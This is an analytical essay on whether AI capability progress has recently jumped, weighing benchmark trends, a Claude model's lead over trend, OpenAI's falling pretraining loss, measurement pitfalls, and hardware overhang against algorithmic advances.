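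Even Christiano expects a jump under some conditions. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people wouldn't or couldn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. In both cases, something prevents people from using up the available gains gradually. A pause that banned the use of AI for AI research and then ended abruptly would meet the first condition.

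## Has AI progress jumped so far, and was hardware the cause?

AI's own progress is more direct evidence than bets or other technologies. People have pointed to three breaks in the trend: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a steep improvement in OpenAI's basic training results since early 2026.

### Reasoning models in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The other two measures are an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

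For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test. This penalises curves that fit the past closely but predict badly.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the study did not establish an exact growth rate.

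WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects ideal for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

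In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The best score rose by about 8.4 points a year from December 2021 to December 2023, from 109 to 126, and then by about 14 points a year to reach 154 by the end of 2025.

AI Impacts' method puts the jump at about seven months of progress. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142 in December 2024, up from 132 for the best model in May. At the earlier rate, that ten-point gain would have taken about 14 months, but it took seven. It was also spread over two releases, because the smaller o1-mini had already scored 136 in September. The scores have error margins of several points, so the estimate is rough, but it is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required. A ten-year jump would have been 84 points, more than twice the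 difference between GPT-3.5 and the best model of 2025.

Progress has continued at the faster pace since then, without clearly speeding up again. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 in December 2025, and its *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, so the rate is still about 14 points a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A straight line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that line:

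5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months of progress.

A separate analysis found more than eight months of progress in two months. Most of the difference comes from whether one counts the two months that had passed since Opus 4.6.

| Method | Total progress | Progress beyond the two months that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the trend (5.8 points at 13.6 a year) | about 7 months | 5 months |
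| Gain since Opus 4.6, read from a graph (8 points at 15.7 a year) | 6 months | 4 months |
| New growth rate relative to the old (4.28 × 2 months) | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |

The 4.28 figure comes from Anthropic's earlier estimate that growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year after Opus 4.6. At 67.4 points a year, the score would rise about 11 points in two months, but the graph shows a rise of only about 8. The gap may come from reading the graph by eye, or from a fitted line that doesn't pass exactly through Opus 4.6's score.

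The choice of starting point matters even more. If the faster period starts at Opus 4.5 instead, growth rises only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. A single strong model raises the apparent growth rate far more when the period is short, so height above the trend is a better measure of the jump. By that measure, the jump was about five months of progress.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored only about one point above the old trend line. This suggests that Mythos Preview was a one-off, perhaps because it was a bigger model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which would fit a model roughly five times as large. But Opus 4.7 is poor evidence on whether Mythos Preview could speed up research, because it came out too soon to benefit much from such help.

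By November, a one-off jump was a less complete explanation of Anthropic's progress, given its later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index. The index includes unreleased models, and its recent trend is about 29 points a year. According to dprkay, METR argued against a jump alone, but a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

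According to a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, something else must have caused OpenAI's, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL explains both, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Anthropic's speedup would then have come from catching up, rather than from the whole field speeding up a second time.

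### The fall in pretraining loss

The third break concerns pretraining, the stage before RL in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure it by the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%.

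In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models and proposed that developers use such figures to set shared safety limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR. The 13 models were all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

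From February to November 2026, the new rate gives a fall of 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Those nine months therefore put progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. Several models contributed, so this was rapid progress rather than a single huge jump.

But the result depends heavily on which earlier period sets the trend. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a fall of 0.08. Epoch AI dates those models a year apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. At the earlier pace of 0.08 a year, the 2026 improvement equals only about a year and a half of progress in nine months, which puts it less than nine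 months ahead of that trend.

GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, also had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out over a year later. Part of the improvement in 2026 therefore only brought newer models to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

Still, an acceleration is not what steady growth in computation would normally produce. Scaling laws, the formulas that researchers use to predict loss, often have the form

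L = E + A ÷ C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the computation used for training, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. A and α are constants estimated from experiments. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of the loss above E. If that excess starts at 1, it falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. The improvements are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, so they shrink even though computation grows at a constant rate. For loss to fall faster, computation has to grow faster or the methods have to improve.

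Loss also doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That 22-point difference equals about two and a half years of progress at the pre-2024 rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

In 2024 and 2025 the capability indexes rose quickly while loss hardly moved. In 2026 loss fell much faster, but Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Under this hypothesis, a model with better pretraining may gain less from thinking for longer, so its test scores would rise by less than its loss implies.

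### How much depends on the ruler?

Measuring progress in years requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. For example, METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. These results fit two descriptions of the step between the models. It was larger than all earlier AI progress combined if every extra minute is worth the same, but only about 1.3 doublings if every doubling is worth the same.

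Epoch AI's index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. It converts each test score into ability using an S-shaped curve with the same basic shape for every test. Lewis points out that other curves could fit the data about as well and would give different gaps between models.

Lewis also suggests that a change in the tests could explain the 2024 acceleration, without models having improved any faster. Many new tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, tests released since 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Adding them may have given more weight in the index to what the new models did best.

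METR's time horizon may have the same fault, because it combines a set of very short software tasks with longer ones, on which small gains in reliability have a much larger effect. Lewis finds that progress appears to speed up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones, so the agreement between METR's measure and Epoch AI's is weaker confirmation than it seems. WeirdML V2, which doesn't combine task sets in this way, showed no acceleration. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, and all of it also fits the simpler explanation that RL improved the skills the new tests measure.

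Tests also stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. On a standard S-shaped curve, going from 95% to 98% is the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 72%. On a 100-question test, going from 95% to 98% depends on just three questions, so a few ambiguous ones could create a false jump or hide a real one.

Loss avoids this ceiling and is exactly defined, but its link to useful ability is no clearer. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and over three years at the old one. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked after OpenAI published the figures.

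A change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort comparisons of loss across several years. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model would have about 10% more loss per token. That increase, about 0.09, would be enough to hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The flat period before 2026 might then be partly an illusion. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

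Release dates can also create apparent jumps. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 13.6 points a year, and the company usually announces each model four months after finishing it. If it announces one model immediately, the public sees a jump of about 4.5 points, which is most of Mythos Preview's lead. Nobody outside Anthropic has the dates needed to check whether this happened. The unreleased models in METR's graph suggest that progress inside the company comes in smaller steps. In two cases, dprkay found gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points between models with the same date, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

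Revenue avoids some of these difficulties, and Lewis thinks it may be the least bad measure. But it also reflects competition and customers' habits. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that revenue at the leading companies seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

### An overhang, faster research or both?

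If developers are using up a hardware overhang, their training runs should be growing faster than the stock of chips, and progress should slow once the runs are as large as that stock allows. If research has become more productive, models should improve even when their training computation doesn't grow much.

Anthropic's account fits the second pattern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates had usually been too high. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), had earlier reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to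 train.

For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. If training runs had grown as fast as the world's AI hardware, at 3.4-fold a year, a model in 2026 would use

2 × 10²⁵ × 3.4⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Most of the new Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth of that, so ever larger training runs on a backlog of chips can't explain most of Anthropic's recent progress. Mythos Preview may be an exception, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

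Hardware still mattered in other ways. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out the experiments that produced the methods. Much larger runs were also possible if Anthropic had a million H100-equivalents, which could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. Those chips were busy with customers and experiments, but the company might move many of them to training if a discovery made huge runs worthwhile.

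An overhang is a more plausible part of the explanation at OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. A model codenamed Spud then appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the stored-up research and then trained several larger models in quick succession. There was time for this, because outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud.

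This would resemble the catch-up after a pause, except that technical trouble, rather than a rule, would have caused the delay. It would explain both the long flat period and the steep fall after it. gw doesn't claim to know that it is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until there is a better one. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow within a year or two, once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

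Something similar may have happened with RL in 2024 and 2025, when the training method was new but the chips for it already existed. If a developer raised RL from 1% to 50% of its training computation, RL would get fifty times as much computation without any extra chips. That increase can't be repeated, because RL's share can't exceed 100%. Reasoning models also put existing hardware to a new use by spending more computation on each answer. The 2024 jump is therefore the best example so far of new software making existing hardware more useful. It was initially equal to about seven months of progress, and growth was faster afterward.

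AI's contribution to research was probably too small to have started the acceleration in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated early that year that AI had sped up engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. A 1.2-fold speed-up would have raised Anthropic's trend from 13.6 points a year to about 16, well short of 29. Anthropic also interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview's improvements and concluded that AI hadn't helped them significantly, but it hasn't published the details others would need to check this.

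AI's contribution may have grown since. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and Codex, OpenAI's programming system, had contributed to insights about pretraining. Such contributions could help sustain a faster pace even if they didn't cause the original change.

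Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones, which also makes it hard to separate the effects of hardware and research. A company that measures only its large runs will credit the whole gain to its researchers, although most of it would disappear on a small machine.

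Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with typical methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, so the balance may differ for the largest models. But if much of what people call algorithmic progress is the slow work of collecting and filtering text, a single insight is less likely to produce it all at once.

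Todd notes that the price of computing power may be rising, as we would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

The evidence so far suggests that better methods were the main cause and that existing hardware let them take effect quickly. OpenAI could test this by plotting its models' losses against training computation instead of date, a graph that Raschka has asked for. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, their lower losses came from more computation, but if they lie well below it, the methods or the data improved.
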